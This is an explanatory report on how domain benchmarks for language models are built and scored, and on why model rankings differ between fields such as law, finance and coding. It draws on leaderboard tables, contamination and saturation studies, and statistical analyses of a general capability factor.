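# Domain-specific benchmarks for language models: why rankings differ between domains and how the tests are built

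## What is a domain benchmark, and what does a model ranking report?

A benchmark is a test for language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT that take in text and produce text. It consists of a set of questions or tasks (the items), instructions for presenting them to a model, a rule for scoring each answer, and a way of combining the item scores into one figure. Developers use benchmarks to check whether a new model improves on the last one, and buyers use them to choose between models. A domain benchmark covers one field of knowledge or work, such as law, medicine or software engineering. A domain benchmark suite covers many fields and gives a separate result for each, so a hospital and a software firm can each look at the results for their own field. Many rankings combine these results into a single number, the aggregate score. The order of the models then depends on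 which items the test's builders included as well as on the models themselves.

### From reading passages to professional tasks

Early benchmarks each tested one task, such as answering questions about short passages in SQuAD (2016). GLUE (2018) and SuperGLUE (2019) each combined several language tasks, and models overtook the human score on GLUE within a year. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of subjects that people have to study. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions, which cover 57 subjects, from free online sources such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, answered 43.9% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy varied widely between subjects, from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry.

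*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), addressed the problem that developers had been testing their models on different tests. On average, a model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core tests, and some prominent models had no test in common. HELM raised that figure to 96.0% by testing 30 models under the same conditions. All of these scores are now out of date, and newer benchmarks use tasks closer to paid work. In SWE-bench (2023), a model is given a bug report from a real software project and has to fix the bug. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks that professionals wrote from their own fields.

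### Items, instructions and scoring rules

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, an older mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer matches the stored one. A benchmark has construct validity if its task and metric represent the phenomenon well.

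In MMLU, for example, the prompt names the subject, shows up to five solved questions, and then gives the new question with four options. The evaluator's software takes whichever letter the model rates most probable, out of A, B, C and D, as the answer and compares it with the answer key. This scoring rule, called exact match, is the most common one, and 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use it for at least some of their scoring. It needs few resources and gives the same result every time, but it suits only short answers, and even then the software has to ignore differences that don't matter. Arabov (2026), in the university textbook *Natural Language Processing*, recommends removing capitals and final punctuation before the comparison, and accepting a stated range for numbers.

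Software can also score an answer by running it. A SWE-bench item consists of a bug report and the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a change, and the scoring software then runs tests the model hasn't seen. Some of these tests failed on the old code and should pass if the change fixes the bug. The rest already passed and are run again to catch changes that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

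This is less objective than it looks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from a 500-task version of the benchmark that engineers had already checked by hand. The auditors found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests imported a function by a name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct repair would fail unless the model happened to use that name. The auditors had picked tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. But they found about 82 faulty tasks, which means that at least 16% of the 500 are faulty.

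In the same article, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its endorsement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the project's version history.

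A legal memo or a diagnosis has no answer key to match and no tests to run, so graders use a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet. In Arabov's example, a legal answer must cite the specific article of the code. The grader may be a person or another language model, called an LLM judge. In Bean and colleagues' sample, which ends in 2024, 17.1% of benchmarks used LLM judges for at least part of the scoring and 13.0% used human ratings.

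Judges can be wrong or biased. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check a judge against human grades on a representative sample. It also warns that when test builders decide to automate, they tend to favour whatever a machine can score easily. This is a risk for domain benchmarks because a field whose practitioners mostly write long documents can end up with a multiple-choice test.

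In a pairwise preference test, a person or a judge model sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, without a standard of correctness. A statistical model then converts many of these choices into a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players. On the usual chess scale, a 100-point lead means the higher-rated model should win about 64% of comparisons. A rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, and it depends on which prompts people chose to submit.

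### Domain, skill, format and language

In one of MMLU's law questions, a salesman ignores a "no salesmen" sign and is hurt by explosives that the owner buried in the driveway, and the task is to decide whether he can recover damages. The domain is law, the skill is applying a rule to facts, the format is multiple choice and the language is English. Changing only one of these, for instance by requiring a written opinion on the same case, might well change how the models rank.

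People often confuse the four, partly because "domain" has more than one meaning. Liang and colleagues define a test scenario as a combination of task, domain and language, but by "domain" they mean the kind of text, who produced it and when, such as clinical notes by present-day doctors or tweets from Egypt. News and social media are different domains in that sense. In this report, "domain" means a field of knowledge or work.

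Test format alone can greatly change a model's score. When Liang and colleagues gave Meta's OPT model each answer option of a commonsense test in a separate prompt, it scored 79.1%, among the best results of 2022. When they put all the options in one prompt, after five worked examples, the model scored 30.2% on the same test, close to guessing. So if a suite tests law by multiple choice and coding by running programs, a gap between a model's two scores reflects differences in both domain and format, and readers can't separate the two effects from the scores alone.

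A domain score also depends on skills that other domains require. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could complete the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. A low mathematics score caused by such errors suggests that the model has trouble applying what it knows, which would hurt its accounting score too. Language matters most in fields that vary by country. Arabov notes that models trained mostly on international text often overlook local law and school curricula, and translating an English law test would not reveal this.

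### From scores to a ranking

To make a leaderboard, an evaluator runs every model on the same items, averages the item scores within each domain, combines the domain averages into one score, and ranks the models by that score. The simplest way to combine the averages is to take a weighted average. The test's composition, meaning the mix of domains, skills, formats and languages among its items, determines the weights.

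Suppose Model A scores 90 in law and 60 in coding, while Model B scores 70 in law and 75 in coding.

| Share of law in the test | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 72.5 | A |
| 3/7 (about 43%) | 72.9 | 72.9 | tie |
| 30% | 69 | 73.5 | B |

If *w* is the share of law, A's total is 60 + 30*w* and B's is 75 − 5*w*. The totals are equal when 35*w* = 15, which gives *w* = 3/7. Only the mix of fields changes from row to row. It can reverse the ranking because each model leads in one field. If A led in both, no mix could put B ahead.

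Test builders set such weights even when they don't mean to. The MMLU data used in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) has 13,232 items across 56 subjects, with between 91 and 1,534 items per subject and a median of 173. A plain average over items gives the largest subject 11.6% of the total weight and the smallest 0.7%, whereas equal weighting would give each subject 1.8%. MMLU's collectors relied on questions that were free online, so these weights probably reflect the supply of practice questions more than a judgment about which subjects matter. BenchHub sorts the items of existing benchmarks by field and lets users choose the mix.

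Even in a single domain, a score can describe accuracy on the benchmark's fixed set of questions or on the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates the two. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set while there is too little evidence to tell which would do better on the wider population. A law firm cares about the wider population because its own questions are not in the test. Using a score to estimate accuracy on that population assumes that the items resemble a fair sample of the field's questions, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed drew any of their items at random.

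Researchers compare whole rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact reversal. Suppose four models rank P, Q, R, S in law and Q, R, P, S in coding. P moves two places, Q and R move one place each, and S doesn't move. Spearman's correlation uses the sum of the squared moves, *D*, which is 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. With *n* models and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6*D*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), which here is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Kendall's correlation compares the order of each pair of models. Four of the six pairs keep their order and two flip, so it is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

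Two rankings can have a high rank correlation and still put different models first. Spearman's correlation is 0.8 whether only P and Q trade places or only R and S do, but the second swap hardly matters to someone who wants the best model. In a list of 47 models, swapping the top two leaves the correlation at 0.9999.

### Contamination and saturation

A model's training data may contain the test items or their answers. This is called contamination, and it is like giving students the exam in advance. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a task's identifier and part of its description, and the model reproduced the human programmer's fix. Models from Anthropic and Google also reproduced details of fixes. Arabov points out that outsiders cannot rule out contamination when a developer keeps a model's training data secret.

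Contamination raises scores, but it changes a ranking only if some models benefit more than others. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared the rankings of 47 public models on original items and on paraphrases that tested the same skill. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places, though a shift of that size can change which model ranks first. The method can detect cheating. On GSM8K, a model that the researchers' data source had deliberately trained on the test items fell 17 places once the wording changed. The models were from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation and the four benchmarks were old, so the result may not hold for the models and tests of late 2026.

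A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. For example, the best model might score 95% on a test of 1,000 items and the fifth-best 94%. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, so the gap could easily be chance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with an index that compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap. It finds high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks.

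That count depends heavily on how the index handles test size. To keep large tests from dominating, the index uses the square root of a test's number of items instead of the full number, which makes it treat wider score gaps as noise. With the full number, the benchmarks keep nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stay in the same saturation band. The index can also flag a test on which the leading models have similarly low scores, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. They add that saturation is not in itself a defect, because on a valid test it can mean that models have mastered the task.

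In a ranking that spans several domains, saturation also changes how much each domain affects the order. If every leading model scores 95 or 96 in law but their coding scores range from 50 to 80, their order in an equal-weight average depends almost entirely on coding.

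## How much do model rankings change from one domain to another?

The top model often changes from one domain to the next, but the broad order from strong to weak changes much less. Many of the changes at the top are small enough to be due to chance, because two equally able models rarely get the same score on a limited set of questions.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose two models each answer about 80% of 150 items correctly, on separate sets of items. Each score has a standard error of about √(0.8 × 0.2/150), or 3.3 percentage points. This is the typical distance between the score and the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar items. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 times as large, about 4.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap extends about 9 points either way.

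Giving both models the same items usually reduces the uncertainty, because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Only items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the gap between their scores. If these make up 10% of the test, the standard error falls to √(0.10/150), or 2.6 points, and the uncertainty to about 5 points.

Showing that Model A's lead over Model B is larger in law than in coding takes more data than showing that A leads in one of those domains, because both leads are measured with error. If the models answer the same 150 questions in each domain, and one is right and the other wrong on 10% of them, the two leads have to differ by about 7 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

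### The APEX tables

Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* are four tests of professional work. APEX-1 asks for a single reply to each task in law, consulting, banking or medicine. APEX-Agents tests agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as email and spreadsheets. The other two tests cover accounting and software engineering. In late September 2026, three models ranked first across the four tests: Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The task counts below come from Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*.

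| Test | Tasks | Leader | Runner-up | Gap | Uncertainty in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-1 | 400 | Muse Spark 1.2, 75.6% ±2.3 | Muse Spark 1.3, 74.0% ±2.3 | 1.6 | ±3.3 |
| APEX-Agents | 240 | Sonnet 5.5, 75.5% ±4.7 | Opus 5.5, 73.5% ±4.9 | 2.0 | ±6.8 |
| APEX-Accounting | 100 | Opus 5.5, 61.8% ±4.0 | Fable 5.1, 61.0% ±3.7 | 0.8 | ±5.4 |
| APEX-SWE | 200 | Opus 5.5, 67.6% ±5.9 | Sonnet 5.5, 66.4% ±6.1 | 1.2 | ±8.5 |

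The last column combines the two published margins as if the models had taken separate tests, which tends to overstate the uncertainty. Even allowing for that, no leader is close to being clearly ahead. Sonnet 5.5 beat Opus 5.5 by 2.0 points on agent tasks and lost to it by 1.2 points in software engineering. That is a swing of 3.2 points, with an uncertainty of about 11 points. If two models were equally good at everything and had no other competitors, each would lead at least one of four tests seven times out of eight. Fable 5.1, also from Anthropic, came second, third or fourth on all four tests.

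A model's absence from a top five can mean a low score or no test at all. Sonnet 5.5, which led on agent tasks, is missing from the top five on APEX-1 and in accounting. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* dates its evaluation of Sonnet 5.5 to 28 September, so Mercor may not have run the model on every test yet. New releases also change the order quickly. In a later table, from Mercor's *APEX newsletter*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the agent tasks with 82.4% ±4.3, and its lead of 6.9 points over Sonnet 5.5 was just larger than the uncertainty in that lead, 6.4 points.

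The four tests differ in format and scoring as well as field. APEX-1 and APEX-Agents both cover law, consulting and banking, so a change of leader between them probably has more to do with format than domain. APEX-1 gives partial credit, while APEX-SWE counts only complete successes.

Comparing jobs within APEX-1 avoids most of these problems. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index*, Google models led all four jobs on 21 November 2026: Gemini 4 Carbon in law, Gemini 4 Argon in consulting and banking, and Gemini 4 Neon in medicine. Each job has 100 tasks, a quarter of the total, so the margins of error should be roughly twice those of the full test, or about 6.5 points for the gap between two models. The leads in law, consulting and medicine were 1.1 points or less. Only Argon's 5.1-point lead in banking might exceed the margin of error if the models were compared task by task.

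The agent test has a similar pattern. In early September, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first in law and consulting and Fable 5.1 first in banking. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 1.9 points in consulting. In banking, Astra was outside the top three and trailed Fable 5.1 by at least 2.5 points. The gap between the two models therefore changed by at least 4.4 points, which is suggestive but less than the 7 points needed in the example above.

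Rankings can change as much within a field as between fields. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs* splits software engineering into building connections between services and diagnosing failures in running systems. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Opus 5 scored almost the same on building connections, at 64.2% and 64.0%. On diagnosis, Opus 5 scored 63.5%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash placed below the third-ranked model, which scored 54.2%.

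Raw scores from different domains can't be compared directly, because some tests are harder than others and their relative difficulty for models changes over time. In December 2025, Mercor (2025) reported a best score of 77.9% in law and 64% in consulting. By November 2026, the best score had risen to 79.7% in law and 87.0% in consulting.

Agents also vary from one attempt to the next. In its September revision of the agent test, Mercor (2026) found that a model might search for missing information in one run and not in another. GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts, the highest share of any model, but other models with similar average scores passed more tasks on at least one attempt. Which model is better depends on whether the user can check the work and try again.

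Mercor has a commercial interest in this market because it licenses more than 50,000 tasks made by the same network of experts and advertises them as ready for training. A developer that buys these tasks could gain an advantage on APEX without seeing the hidden test items. The tables contain no evidence that this happened, but outsiders can't rule it out.

### Vals AI's results in law, finance and science

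On 6 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's overall index with 68.90%, ahead of Sonnet 5.5 (67.04%) and Opus 5.5 (66.97%). It also led Vals AI's financial analysis test by 4 points. In Vals AI's *LegalBench* table of 1 October, Argon came third with 88.30%, behind Fable 5 (88.56%) and Fable 5.1 (88.51%). Argon's standing was therefore fairly stable, at or within 0.3 points of the top on all three.

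Scores on LegalBench, a collection of public legal reasoning tasks, are so close together that ranks mean little. Grok 4.6 ranked 13th and its successor, Grok 4.7, ranked 32nd, though their scores differed by only 1.9 points. A March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within 4.3 points of first place.

Tests in which agents do legal and financial work separate models much more. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* collects results up to late November 2026. In these results, Sonnet 5.5 ranked first on the overall index but 20th of 27 models on a legal index. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which later took first place overall, also led in financial analysis and in building web applications, but it scored 32.09% on tax questions, compared with 52.30% for the best model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked 7th overall but first in science, and Gemini 4 Neon ranked second overall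 and first in both finance and law.

A 20-point gap in tax is too large to attribute to sampling error unless the test is very small, so these results are better evidence of real domain differences than the APEX leads. But Vals AI highlights each model's strongest and weakest results from a dozen or more tests in its announcements, which makes profiles look more uneven than they are. The number of models ranked also varies between tests. Fable 5.2 ranked 27th in tax, but that was out of 84 models, so it was still in the top third.

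Scoring rules can exaggerate a gap too. On a version of the Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of drafting and review tasks from the legal software company Harvey, Fable 5.2 scored 5% and Meta's Muse Ember 25%. But the best model in Vals AI's legal index met 96.3% of this test's individual criteria. An answer evidently counts toward the headline score only if it meets every criterion, so a model can lose most of its score through a few omissions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, 10th overall, came last of 29 on this test. Vals AI attributed its weak legal and tax results partly to a tendency not to commit to a conclusion that the facts supported.

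Two rankings for the same profession can also disagree. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Legal Index* ranked Fable 5.2 first with 63 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 62. Only 45% of that index's weight comes from questions about law, and the rest comes from general tests of office work, reasoning, long documents and tool use. Artificial Analysis' leading entry also used maximum reasoning effort, while Vals AI ran Fable 5.2 at a lower level. Fable 5.2 led in coding on Artificial Analysis and trailed on legal tasks at Vals AI, but the choice of law test accounts for part of that drop. The drop alone doesn't show that the model is weak in law.

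A model's score in a domain can also depend on which company hosts it. Vals AI ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), through several hosts. Its legal score was 75.8% through its developer, Moonshot AI, and 60.6% through the hosting company Baseten, although its overall accuracy differed by no more than the margin of error. Rankings also vary within finance, where no single model led all nine question categories in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* results from June 2026.

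### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers often express the distance between open-weight models and the best closed ones as a lag in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* takes an open-weight model's score on Artificial Analysis' general index and finds the earliest closed model with the same score. In June 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched GPT-5.4, which gave a lag of 3.4 months. The lag had peaked at nearly 10 months in December 2024. The research group Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months on its own general index for early 2026.

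Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than they do in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October 2026. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lower end of that range is the same as Epoch AI's general figure.

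It isn't clear how much of the extra lag is due to the domain. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by eight to ten months on tests with private items and by four to six months on tests with public ones. Using private rather than public items therefore seems to change the lag about as much as moving from general tests to cybersecurity does. A proper comparison of domains would use the same models in the same month, on equally private tests.

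Individual open-weight models provide much clearer evidence of uneven ability. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on Vals AI's overall index when it came out. It scored 63.64% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long command-line tasks, while Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 12.63%. In financial analysis, Inkling scored higher, with 67.54% to Kimi's 61.49%. The gap between the two models shifted by 57 percentage points, more than sampling error could plausibly explain. Newer versions also improve unevenly. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37.50% in legal research, down from 46.15% for Kimi K3.

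### Evidence that the broad order holds

In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), ten models wrote questions for one another. A panel of three other models checked each question before the opponent received it, and then graded the answer. A model earned points for correct answers and for valid questions that its opponent got wrong, and lost points for faulty questions.

Chen and colleagues compared a tournament in which models chose their own subjects with six tournaments that were each limited to one domain. In each of the six, every pair of models met under the same rules. The six results, combined with equal weight, gave a ranking that had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the free-choice ranking. No model moved more than one place, and the top two stayed the same.

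That correlation compares two averages over many domains, though. It shows that the overall order hardly depended on the mix of subjects, and a model can keep its place in such an average while its rank in single domains goes up and down. The ranks of four of the ten models illustrate this:

| Model | Quantitative | Code | Science | Humanities | Language | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
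| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The humanities ranking differs most from the others. Its rank correlations with the other five domains are between 0.04 and 0.30, while those among the other five are between 0.61 and 0.96. The models answered 98.3% of the valid humanities questions correctly, so their answers barely separated them. Opponents got a valid question wrong in only about 13 of the 900 rounds, whereas the judges rejected about 130 questions as faulty. The humanities ranking therefore depended mostly on which models wrote sound questions, so it is not good evidence that GPT-5.2 has a special talent for the subject. GPT-5.2 also ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, which could plausibly hurt it more in mathematics than in history.

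*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it used the same question format and grading rubric in all four of its fields: finance, marketing, general business and product management. It tested six models on the same 413 open-ended questions about European business decisions. Experts wrote the questions and graded the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The models ranked in mostly the same order in each field, except that GPT-5.5, second overall, did relatively worse in finance. Arnal and colleagues suggest that it may be weaker with numbers.

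The overall order is secure, but the exception in finance is less so. In repeated smaller samples of the questions, about 100 shared questions were typically enough to separate every model from the next one in the ranking at a 1% significance level, and the full set has four times as many. Finance has only 74 questions, though, and the experts often disagreed: the rankings implied by two experts' rubric scores for the same answers had a Kendall correlation of only 0.35. The six models were also far apart, with the best solving 56.9% of the tasks and the weakest 18.4%. Such an order is more likely to hold across fields than one among five leading models within 3 points of each other. The four fields are also closely related, so the result is weak evidence for how a ranking in marketing would carry over to chemistry.

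### Rank changes under pure chance

Reports on domain differences often quote the gap between a model's best and worst rank, but this gap is above zero even when domains make no difference. If ten equally able models are ranked in six domains, each ranking is a random order. A given model's best rank will be about 2 on average and its worst about 9, a gap of seven places. Luck in different domains doesn't cancel out because the gap uses only the two extreme ranks, and the average gap grows as more domains are added.

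In Chen and colleagues' six domains, the average gap is 4.3 places, or 2.8 without humanities. These gaps are smaller than seven because the ten models differ in ability, which keeps their order more stable. But the gaps alone don't show how much of the remaining movement comes from the domains. Measuring that would require simulating models with the same spread of ability but no domain strengths, giving them tests of the same length, and checking how far their ranks move.

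An evaluator can also get such a baseline from real data by running every model on the same items at the same settings, keeping the format and scoring rule constant, and randomly splitting each domain's items into two halves. If the rankings from the two halves of the law test agree no better than the rankings from a law half and a coding half, there is no sign of a domain effect. Comparing two law tests from different builders would be a stricter check, because the builders' choices would also contribute to the disagreement between the rankings.

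Chen and colleagues split the games in their main tournament into two halves and compared how often each model failed in each domain. The failure rates in the two halves had a correlation of 0.81. In domains where a model had failed in the first half, it failed 18.3% of the time on second-half questions written by a different model, compared with 3.6% in domains where it had not failed before. This suggests that weaknesses persist, but the same pattern would appear if some models were weaker in most domains or some domains were harder for most models. To isolate models' weaknesses in particular domains, the researchers would need to subtract each model's average failure rate and each domain's average failure rate before comparing the halves.

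## If scores on different benchmarks rise together, why do rankings still differ?

Some models are much better than others at nearly everything, so scores on different benchmarks rise together. Models also have strengths and weaknesses in particular domains. In data that mix old and new models, wide gaps in general ability mostly hide these domain differences. Among the leading models of a single month, the gaps in general ability are narrow, so domain differences can determine the rankings.

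### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and only about 0.11 lower, at 0.68, for two in different categories. (One paragraph of Epoch AI's page swaps 0.79 and 0.68, which contradicts the page's own summary.) The medians are more reliable than the figures for single pairs, because some pairs share only five models. With five models, a correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the two rankings are identical or exactly reversed.

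Scores on MMLU's subjects are even more closely correlated. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* uses the answers of 4,272 models to questions in 56 subjects. Correlations between models' accuracy in any two subjects range from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. Every subject has the same format, language and scoring rule, so differences in these can't lower the correlations. The models are also less varied than their number suggests. About 98% are community-made variants of a few base models, and half of those with a recorded size have around 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

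The same analysis estimates a general ability for each model and compares the resulting ranking with the ranking in each subject. The rank correlation is 0.995 for professional accounting and 0.993 for professional law, but only 0.442 for college mathematics. The high correlations are partly due to the method, which pulls each subject's estimates towards the general one. A small number of questions doesn't fully explain the low correlation for college mathematics, because US foreign policy has only 99 questions and still reaches 0.985. Difficulty may be part of the reason, since the models did badly on MMLU's mathematics subjects and luck affects the ranking more when many answers are guesses.

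### The general factor

Principal component analysis replaces many scores with a few. The analyst puts all the benchmarks on a common scale, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, which is called the first component. If its weights are all positive and similar, it is close to a plain average. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first.

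Each component accounts for a share of the total variance, meaning the differences between models across all the tests. If *K* tests correlate with each other at about *r*, the first component's share is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*. That share would be 20% for five unrelated tests and 92% for five that correlate at 0.9.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to benchmarks created since 2023. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies it to five well-known tests, and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applies it to twelve tests from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) takes ten tests from the same leaderboard and uses factor analysis, a related method that models only the variation that tests share.

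| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | created since 2023 | about 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In each analysis, one dimension, called the general factor, accounts for far more of the variation than any other, and a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in human test scores in 1904. In people, the largest dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance.

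The shares are hard to compare. A small set of similar tests produces a high figure, and Krakauer's set was the smallest. Zhu counted the same model at different reasoning settings as separate entries. Epoch AI lacked scores for many combinations of model and benchmark, and filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. Two of the analyses also use the same leaderboard, so they don't independently confirm each other.

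### Why similar models swap places

A simple model of scores shows how a strong general factor can coexist with unstable rankings. Suppose that a model's score in a domain is its general ability plus a separate strength or weakness in that domain, unrelated to its general ability or to its strengths elsewhere. Let *g* be the variance of general ability among the models and *s* the variance of the domain part. Two domain scores have only general ability in common, so their covariance is *g*. Each score has variance *g* + *s*, which makes the correlation between the two domains

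*r* = *g*/(*g* + *s*).

Two models swap places when the gap between their scores has opposite signs in the two domains. If scores follow a normal distribution with correlation *r* between the domains, the gaps also have correlation *r*, and the models swap places with probability arccos(*r*)/π. This probability is one half when the domains are unrelated (*r* = 0) and zero when they agree perfectly (*r* = 1).

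Now suppose that the domain part has a standard deviation of 5 points. In a group of old and new models, general ability might have a standard deviation of 15 points, giving it nine times the variance of the domain part. In a group of similar models, the standard deviation of general ability might be only 5 points.

| Group | General ability (SD) | Domain part (SD) | Correlation between domains | Pairs that swap | First component with 12 domains |
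|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new models | 15 | 5 | 0.9 | 14% | 91% |
| Similar models | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 33% | 54% |

The domain strengths are equally large in both groups. The groups differ only in their spread of general ability, and the narrower spread among the similar models more than doubles the share of pairs that change order. In that group, a third of the pairs change order between any two domains, even though one component accounts for over half of the variance.

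A model that trails another by 2 points in general ability will lead it in a given domain 39% of the time, but one that trails by 15 points will lead only about 2% of the time.

If scores are roughly normally distributed, the same formula applied to Epoch AI's correlations implies that about 25% of model pairs swap places between two benchmarks from different categories, and about 20% between two from the same category. Much of the reordering between domains would therefore also occur between benchmarks in the same domain. The formula doesn't distinguish lasting domain strengths from luck or differences in format.

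### Removing the effects of time and size

Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend on the range of models. One of its measures, METR's Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which would rank in roughly the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ more from other rankings.

Three researchers have tried to measure how much of the general factor comes from such gaps. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied open-weight models on 19 reasoning tasks and found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between tasks. The correlation fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that a model's parameter count could predict.

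Developers of leading models rarely publish the number of parameters, so Zhu used release dates instead. When he extracted three factors from his twelve tests, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the tests shared. Removing the trend over time reduced this to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so the data are also compatible with no drop. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77% after a similar adjustment.

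A general factor remains in all three cases, which isn't surprising because these adjustments don't remove all differences in general ability. For example, a developer may release a small model and a large one on the same day, and the large one will usually be better at most things.

Krakauer also analysed separate periods, using four tests. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models released after that. He suggests that models were becoming more specialised as developers began to train them for step-by-step reasoning. The last figure is weak evidence for this because, with only four models, even four unrelated tests would typically produce a first component with more than half of the variance. Several of the tests were also close to saturation by then. When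 Krakauer kept the old models in the data and added new ones in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90% throughout, as expected if wide gaps in general ability hide the smaller differences.

Zhu advises buyers to compare models released around the same time. A ranking that covers several years mostly reflects how new each model is, which doesn't help someone choose between current ones.

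### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the general factor into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which placed models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. An ordinary average wouldn't work, because few models have taken the same tests, and 60% on a hard benchmark may reflect more ability than 80% on an easy one. The index therefore estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. For each combination of model and benchmark, it uses the formula

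predicted score = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes: WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract visual puzzles.

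| Model's ECI | Predicted score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Predicted score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
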